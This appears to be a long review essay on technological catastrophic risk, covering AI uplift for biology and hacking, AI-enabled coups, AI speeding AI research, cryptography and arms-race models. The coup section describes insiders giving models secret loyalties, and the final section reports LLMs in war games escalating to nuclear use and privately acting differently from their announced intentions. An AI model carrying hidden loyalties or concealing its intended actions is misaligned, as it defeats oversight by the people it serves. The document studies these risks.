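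AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, though it made no clear difference on one test that required long written answers. Earlier results on planning tasks were weaker. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two studies from 2024 that found no significant uplift, followed by one in which people did 2.5 times as well with Claude Opus 4.

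The contrast between the laboratory and computer results suggested that novices mainly lacked tacit knowledge. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial probably understates what a novice could do with AI today. Hong and colleagues had warned against treating their result as a worst case.

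Companies' own trials can be too small to show whether a new AI model makes novices more dangerous. Reflection, an AI company, tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The comparison also measures only the danger that Beam adds beyond Kimi K3. Successive models could each add little but together make novices much more capable.

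*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. They are also closer to being able to cause harm without help.

An attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues provided a working laboratory and all the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and refuse dangerous requests, and health agencies can look for new diseases in wastewater. AI can also improve these defences, but they work only if enough companies and governments adopt them, while a novice can use a helpful model immediately.

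### A hardened network falls to AI

The evidence of dangerous ability is stronger in hacking, which happens entirely on computers. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. AISI built the network, called Zero Energy, with a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

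*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the test network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Without human help, the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

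The conditions favoured the models in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest list:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to signs of an attack.
- One important set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
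- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in setting up the router let the models reach protected parts of the network more easily than AISI had intended.

The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations. Real networks could be harder to attack because they have alert staff, or easier because they have forgotten computers and careless users. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might steer them past problems they could not solve alone.

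The result still shows that a skilled attack can cost less than a security expert earns in a day. At $168 each, attempts on 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000, which many criminal groups could afford. Safeguards make the public versions of these models harder to misuse, but they would offer little protection if someone published a model of similar ability that anyone could modify. In AISI's 2025 tests, such open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking. The gap was smaller in later tests, though AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match the latest advances.

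Defenders can run the same $168 attack on their own network first. They have the source code, can test without hiding and can fix what they find. The proofs that Claude wrote for open-source libraries could eliminate some kinds of weakness. The danger is greatest while attackers can find flaws that defenders have not yet fixed, and this period may last for years in hospitals or power stations that run old software. Most cyberattacks cause theft or disruption rather than mass death, so a catastrophe would probably require an attack on many such essential services at once.

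### Malevolent leaders

Terrorists have killed far fewer people than governments have. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that leaders with malevolent personalities deserve much more attention. By malevolence they mean the dark triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) together with sadism. Their likely examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, whose regimes caused tens of millions of deaths.

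Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people are more likely to seek power and less restrained in how they get it, so a few will reach the top. New technology could then make their rule much worse than in the past. A dictator with advanced AI might watch every citizen, and a regime that no longer depended on a mortal ruler or human soldiers might never end. Althaus and Baumann therefore count malevolent leaders as a source of existential risk.

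Enhancement could make some malevolent people better at hiding their motives. Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests of malevolence that are hard to fake, and political reforms that keep malevolent people out of power. They also want any future genetic selection for intelligence to take malevolent traits into account, since parents who selected only for intelligence might have very clever children who lack a conscience.

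It is hard to know how much of the killing came from the leaders' personalities. Nobody can reliably diagnose a dead dictator, and Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had ideologies, parties and historical circumstances that made mass killing possible. Many of the deaths under Mao came from a famine that officials made worse by exaggerating harvests. A kinder leader with the same beliefs and false reports might also have caused a famine, but would probably have stopped it sooner.

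Intelligence also gives a politician only a modest advantage. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of about 0.27 between intelligence and leadership. If rivals, journalists and voters became more intelligent too, they might see through a manipulative leader more easily. The danger is greater if only a few people are enhanced, or if the enhancement lets a leader act without other people's help.

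### AI-enabled coups

A dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will sign papers and engineers who will keep the electricity running. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days.

Needing many helpers makes a plot harder to carry out, which protects the public, because any one of them could expose it. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If AI did most of the work and the plot needed only 20 people, that chance would be about 82 percent. These figures assume that each person's chance of exposing the plot is independent, which is unrealistic because conspirators choose helpers they trust and watch them closely. Even so, a plot with fewer people is much easier to keep secret.

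*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could help a small group take over even a democracy. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might persist when armies and ministries later used them. Or the leaders of a company or government project could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, hack opponents and persuade the public. The plotters would not need to be unusually intelligent themselves, because they could rely on the AI's abilities.

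Some of this is still a long way off. An AI model can't physically occupy a television station, and armies still depend on people to carry and repair their weapons. Several companies have models of similar ability, so none has a monopoly, and staff might notice and report a plot. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned about a time when AI can do nearly all the work of a company or army. A lead of a few months might matter much more then, if AI were also speeding up AI research. Secret loyalties could be hard to find with today's interpretability tools.

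They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts check models for secret loyalties. They would also give several parts of government access to the most capable systems, so that each could watch the others. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly proposes spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties.

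These proposals conflict with the usual defence against terrorists, which is to restrict access. Each additional organisation with a powerful model makes a monopoly less likely but also adds to *N*, the number of people who could misuse or steal such a model. Governments could partly avoid the conflict by sharing the models only with institutions that check on one another.

### The unilateralist's curse

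People with good intentions can also cause a disaster if each of them is free to act alone. Suppose ten laboratories have each worked out how to make a flu virus spread more easily, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. The scientists all want what is best for humanity, but each laboratory has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging the risk and publishing. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, compared with 10 percent if only one laboratory knew the method.

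Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person in effect makes the decision, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) mentions the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much.

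In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the prospect of nuclear explosives.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the others' views and do what the group would do, even if they privately disagree. If the ten laboratories published only when a majority voted to, at least six would have to make the same mistake for them to publish wrongly. The chance of that is about 1 in 7,000 if their mistakes are independent.

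*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay defending people who act alone, argues that conformity has drawbacks. In February 2020, researchers in Seattle tested flu samples for the new coronavirus without official approval and discovered that it was already spreading locally. If they had waited for everyone to agree, people would have learned of the danger later. The case for conformity is strongest for actions that, unlike testing a stored sample, are hard to reverse and could hurt people far beyond those who take them, such as publishing a recipe for a dangerous virus.

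Enhancement could weaken or strengthen the curse. If better thinking halved each laboratory's chance of error to 5 percent, the chance that at least one of the ten would publish would fall from 65 to 40 percent. But if it also allowed 30 laboratories to make the discovery, the chance would rise to 79 percent. More than doubling the number of capable laboratories would outweigh the lower error rate. More thoughtful scientists might also realise that the others may have had a good reason not to publish, and ask them before going ahead.

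## Earlier arrival of dangerous technologies

A dangerous discovery will probably come sooner if thirty laboratories can make it than if only ten can. Smarter researchers and better AI also speed up discoveries, which leaves less time to prepare for them. How much sooner they come depends on what was limiting the research.

### How added thinking speeds up research

In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), Bostrom imagines a cheap, safe drug that improves all-round mental performance by 1 percent. The gain would hardly be noticeable in one person. But if the world's ten million scientists all took the drug, it would speed up science roughly as much as adding 100,000 scientists would.

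That sum treats research as if it took nothing but scientists. They also need equipment and the results of experiments, and economists often combine these in a formula such as

research output = *L*^*a* × *E*^(1 − *a*)

Here *L* is research labour, which depends on the number, ability and speed of the researchers. *E* is the supply of equipment and experiments, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour matters. If *a* is 0.5, Bostrom's drug speeds up science by only half a percent, and doubling the output takes four times as much labour.

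The formula assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a lack of experiments, for example by picking more informative ones. Sometimes it can't, and then the slowest input limits how fast research can go. Smarter doctors, for example, can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

Research also tends to get harder as a field uses up its easier ideas. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) describes economists' finding that the number of transistor researchers had grown 18-fold since 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at 35 percent a year. With a workforce growing that fast, a 1 percent gain in ability adds about as much as two months of ordinary recruitment. Small enhancements would therefore hardly change when a technology arrives, but large ones could, especially in fields where researchers need little besides a computer.

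### AI that improves AI

AI research is the best-measured case. It is unusual because its product can do some of the research. A company uses its current model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. The experiments lead to a better model, which then does more of the work on the next one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this loop. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic has improved its models 1.9 times as fast as it did in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

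The 1.9 figure measures how fast scores rise on an index of tests with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders must take part of the conclusion on trust. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

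Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

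OpenAI measures something narrower, the share of research tasks that its agents finish without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates this share for tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Between March and October, it rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, rather than from better agents.

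The amount of code written is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

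A simple example shows why code quality matters. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half deciding what to build, and every idea needs a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then only double their ideas, and therefore their code. If their code output rises eightfold, either deciding what to build limited them less than assumed, or much of the extra code is worth less.

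### How much faster the researchers must be working

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more to the growth in models' abilities in recent years than increases in computation have. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers use a great deal of computing power to find out which algorithms work.

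Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic study, reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes from both computation and algorithms, so if computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms used to supply a share *s* of progress, they now have to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. With *a* = 0.5 in the formula above and no extra experiments, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

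| Share of earlier progress due to algorithms | Speed-up needed in algorithms | Rise needed in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 times | 9 times |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | about 6 times |
| Four fifths | 2.25 times | about 5 times |

Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their uplift at about 12 times. But people judge their own uplift badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The tools in that trial are long out of date, but people may still overestimate how much AI helps them.

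A survey at OpenAI points to a much smaller gain. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, but that answer is hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift.

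### Whether the loop could run away

Suppose each unit of progress in AI speeds up research enough to produce *r* further units. If *r* is below 1, total progress is 1/(1 − *r*) times what it would be without this feedback. If *r* is 1 or more, the feedback sustains itself and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple model, that puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, enough to speed up progress by 11 to 25 percent. Writing in September, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the pace could seem unchanged to someone who looked only at released models, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models show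 that it has changed.

A doubling of the pace would fit an *r* of about 0.5, which is stronger than Naam thought but still too weak to cause runaway acceleration. METR's lowest figure, 1.1, would fit his view. But *r* could rise as AI takes over more of the work. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

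One possible limit on this loop is that many new algorithms help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. If computation stopped growing, researchers would no longer get some of the gains that such designs have brought. Davidson expects this to slow the loop only slightly, given how companies probably measure their progress.

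Checking results may become another limit. In October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. People still have to review much of AI research, so if an agent produces ten times as many promising ideas, they have ten times as much to review.

Faster research doesn't necessarily bring faster effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

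This is a good reason to doubt that hospitals or ministries will change as fast as test scores do. It's less reassuring about dangers that need few adopters, such as a new hacking tool, because slow adoption may delay the protection more than the harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

### Research that regulators can't see

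Governments could try to slow the dangerous work instead, but some of it is much easier to detect than the rest. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen calls large, well-funded training projects "Red" research and scattered theoretical work "Blue". Red projects scale up ideas that have partly worked, using data centres whose chips, heat and electricity demand are hard to hide. Blue research may need only ordinary computers and conversations between specialists. It is hard to detect or even define, since a paper on how brains learn might or might not be a step towards AGI.

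Benson-Tilsen thinks that Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion at any given moment, but that Blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run. Human enhancement would probably speed up Blue research more, because Blue research depends more on difficult ideas. It may also suit very clever people, who he suspects are drawn to technical puzzles they can work on alone. Small groups that now work separately might start to build on each other's ideas and make more progress than their number suggests.

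He doesn't think Red research is easy to control. The companies doing it have the money to lobby against new laws and recruit gifted people. Stigma also deters people less when a job pays very well.

Red and Blue may be getting harder to tell apart. California's law on frontier AI, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Kaplan's figures show that a model can be among the best in the world with fewer. If algorithms keep becoming about six times more efficient each year, training a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. A fixed limit would then miss models as capable as those lawmakers had in mind.

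A limit on ability would stay useful for longer, but someone has to measure the ability. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea, but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A company could stay within such a limit and still make its models much more capable.

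If many new algorithms work well only in large models, as Davidson says, theorists will eventually need a large computer to test their ideas. A government that controlled the biggest experiments could catch those ideas at that stage, though not ideas that work on a small scale.

### Technologies that bring others with them

Even research towards a safe technology can hasten a dangerous one. Bostrom's main example of a technology coupling in *Superintelligence* is that work on whole brain emulation could lead to brain-inspired AI. Some people favour emulation because an emulated brain would inherit human motives. Building one would require detailed brain scans and a good understanding of how brain cells behave. Long before scientists could copy a whole brain, they might know enough to use some of its methods in an AI that didn't work like a person. Bostrom considers such AI especially risky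 because its designers might not understand why it worked.

Partial knowledge of the brain has led to AI before, even though no one has yet emulated a cat's brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and that others combine these signals. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima designed an artificial neural network based on this arrangement. Its successors greatly improved image recognition in 2012.

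The example matters less now than it did in 2014, because engineers have built very capable AI without emulating brains. AI is already advancing so fast that extra neuroscience would probably do little to speed it up. But any plan that speeds up one kind of research for its safety benefits, including research on linking brains to computers, could still make a dangerous technology arrive earlier.

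### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone can break this protection just by thinking of a shortcut. In 2022 the Belgian mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a method that the American standards agency was considering as a defence against future quantum computers. Their program took about an hour on one processor core, which is too little computing for data centre inspectors to notice.

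OpenAI and Anthropic have told the American government about cryptographic weaknesses they found with AI, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The agency both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, so it has more than one reason to want such findings kept secret.

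The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A case from the 1970s supports this reasoning. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented an encryption method that the agency kept secret. Four years later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently and published it, and it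 became the basis of much of the internet's security.

Secrecy can still help if it lasts long enough for defenders to act. Suppose that replacing a weak encryption method everywhere takes eight years and that outsiders would find the weakness in five. Secrecy then leaves the public exposed for three years instead of eight. Pausing the design of replacements would lengthen that exposure, while pausing the search for further attacks might help, but only if nobody else was looking. Spies can also copy encrypted messages now and read them once they know the weakness, so a replacement protects only messages sent afterwards. Formal verification can prove that a program carries out a method correctly, but that doesn't help if the method itself is weak.

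AI may still have done more good than harm here by finding the weaknesses before an attacker did. SIKE's designers lost years of work when Castryck and Decru published their attack, but the attack kept a flawed method from becoming a standard. The benefit is smaller for methods that billions of devices already use.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm as well as good. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. A bomb actually requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, but physicists in the early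 1930s could not have known this.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. At present, police can't reliably stop people from secretly preparing an attack, and countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to act. Among billions of people, a few would be willing to use almost any weapon. Bostrom considers far more effective policing and global government as remedies, with surveillance of everyone in the most extreme version. He acknowledges that these powers could lead to tyranny.

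Faster research increases the number of inventions made before the world is ready for a catastrophically dangerous one. Suppose each major invention has a 0.1 percent chance of being that dangerous, people make ten a year, and adequate protection takes 50 years to build. The chance of making at least one such invention in that time is about 39 percent. If enhancement doubles the rate of invention but institutions improve no faster, the chance rises to 63 percent. If enhancement also halves the time needed to build the protection, the chance stays at 39 percent.

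How dangerous a technology is depends on what else people have invented, so the urn analogy is misleading in giving every ball a fixed colour. An engineered virus that would have ended civilisation in 1926 might be containable in a world with wastewater testing, good masks and vaccines that take weeks to make. Further inventions can therefore make an existing technology less dangerous, and a society that stopped inventing would keep whatever weaknesses it already had.

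A supporter of the hypothesis can answer that a single dangerous technology could cause a catastrophe if it arrives before the inventions that would have made it harmless. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of this. A century without such a technology is weak evidence that one won't arrive, particularly if people are about to start inventing things much faster.

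## Arms races over intelligence

Developers may build a dangerous technology sooner and less carefully because they fear a rival will build it first. Cognitive enhancement can change who is ahead in such a race, and it can also be the technology rivals are racing to develop.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own safety level, and otherwise works as intended.

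A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

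*s* − Δ ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower, so its safety level is Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader's capability is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.5, the lead is 0.3. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, the chance is 40 percent, and with 0.3 or less the leader can take full precautions. At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain if the leader took full precautions and the follower promised not to overtake. But the follower would gain even more by breaking the promise. This commitment problem also causes wars.

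### Rivals, hostility and information

One unit of capability is worth as much speed as dropping every precaution, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. With *n* teams, the average lead is µ ÷ (*n* + 1). If µ is no larger than *e*, the chance of disaster when everyone knows everyone's capability is therefore

1 − µ ÷ (*e* × (*n* + 1))

More teams mean smaller leads and fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues give longer formulas for larger values of µ and for teams that know less. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

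| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. The race is also always at least as safe when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, as when they know them. This is because teams that know they are nearly tied cut their precautions sharply, while teams without that information have to choose one level of precaution for every possible situation.

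The other patterns have exceptions. If µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams face a 56 percent risk when each knows only its own capability, compared with 42 percent when they know each other's. Adding teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

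In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies can now compare released models on public tests within days, though they can still hide unreleased ones. This has probably moved the race towards the more dangerous columns of the table.

The analysis leaves out customers, regulators and sabotage, and it assumes that teams judge the danger correctly. A team that underestimates the danger would take fewer precautions than the formula predicts, while a team whose customers insist on reliable products might take more.

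### How enhancement changes the race

Suppose an enhancement adds 0.2 to one team's capability in the two-team example, where enmity is 1. If the leader gets it, the lead grows to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 50 percent. If the follower gets it, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance rises to 90 percent. If both get it, the lead and the chance of disaster stay the same.

An enhancement that multiplied everyone's capability would widen the gaps between teams, which lowers the risk. For two hostile, well-informed teams, raising µ from 2 to 3 lowers it from 42 to 30 percent. An AI assistant that anyone can rent may have the opposite effect by helping weaker teams catch up. If it reduced µ from 2 to 1, the risk would rise to 67 percent. Cheap assistants could also let more teams enter the race. But companies use their best unreleased models for their own research, which may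 widen the leaders' advantage.

Enhancement can also raise the stakes. If the winner's AI will go on to improve itself, coming second is much worse than in an ordinary business. In the formulas, this works like greater enmity between the teams, even if they have no ill will toward each other.

Finally, better analysis and espionage would help each team learn more about its rivals. In the race model this usually adds danger, but the teams in it can learn only how capable their rivals are. They can't verify each other's precautions or sign an agreement that depends on those precautions. Better inspection could therefore make a race safer.

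### Races to enhance people

People could also race because a rival is about to become more intelligent. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that AI developers might hurry if they feared that enhanced people would replace them as leaders of the field or stop their work. A government might rush to build AGI if another country was enhancing its people and refusing to share the method. He offers these as possible reasons against human enhancement, not as predictions.

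For now, these reasons are weak. Genetically enhanced children would need about two decades to become researchers, and AI companies already have rivals who could overtake them within months. The fear would be more realistic if someone found a quick way to enhance adults. It would also matter more if governments halted AI development for decades, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, because enhanced children would then have time to grow up before the race resumed.

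Governments' documented interest in enhancement mostly concerns soldiers, and the gains they seek are modest. The US Air Force has given pilots stimulants to keep them awake on long missions. In 2017 DARPA began funding research on whether stimulating nerves could help people learn foreign languages and other skills faster. In 2021 the British and German defence ministries published a joint study of human augmentation that covered drugs, brain interfaces and genetic engineering.

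Rivalry between countries has been part of the argument for research on augmented soldiers. When a French military ethics committee approved such work in 2020, the defence minister, Florence Parly, said that other countries did not share France's scruples and that France had to prepare.

There is much less evidence for claims about secret programmes. In 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the American director of national intelligence, wrote that China had experimented on its soldiers to give them enhanced abilities. He published no evidence, and China rejected the accusation. In 2013 the magazine *Vice* claimed that China was engineering "genius babies". It based this on a study in which the Chinese company BGI looked for genetic variants in very intelligent volunteers, not on a national breeding programme.

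Singapore is the clearest case of a government trying to raise its population's intelligence, and it used no new technology. In 1984 it gave some children of university-educated mothers priority in school admissions, because Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew worried that educated women were having too few children. The policy was so unpopular that the government dropped it the next year.

A race could still start from a false belief. In the late 1950s many American politicians thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built more of its own. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful. A secret programme to enhance embryos would be even harder for outsiders to detect and measure than a missile force, and its results would not appear for years.

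### AI models in simulated crises

Governments under this kind of pressure may turn to AI for advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence which options those people see.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two fictional superpowers in nuclear crises. Of the 21 games, 20 went nuclear. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side that made the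 move knew it was an accident.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It rarely used nuclear weapons without a deadline but used them in every game with one. Twice, an accident turned its extreme choices into all-out nuclear war. A race creates a similar deadline if the losing side expects to be powerless afterwards.

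In every game about a rising power overtaking a declining one, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted. But the scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, which weakens this evidence. The rules also awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so escalating was partly good strategy. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to settle much, and that he can't fully separate the effects of deadlines from those of the scenarios they came with.

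Jensen and colleagues found far less use of nuclear weapons with a different study design. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as multiple-choice questions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model selected nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 percent. The models selected a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real military doctrines.

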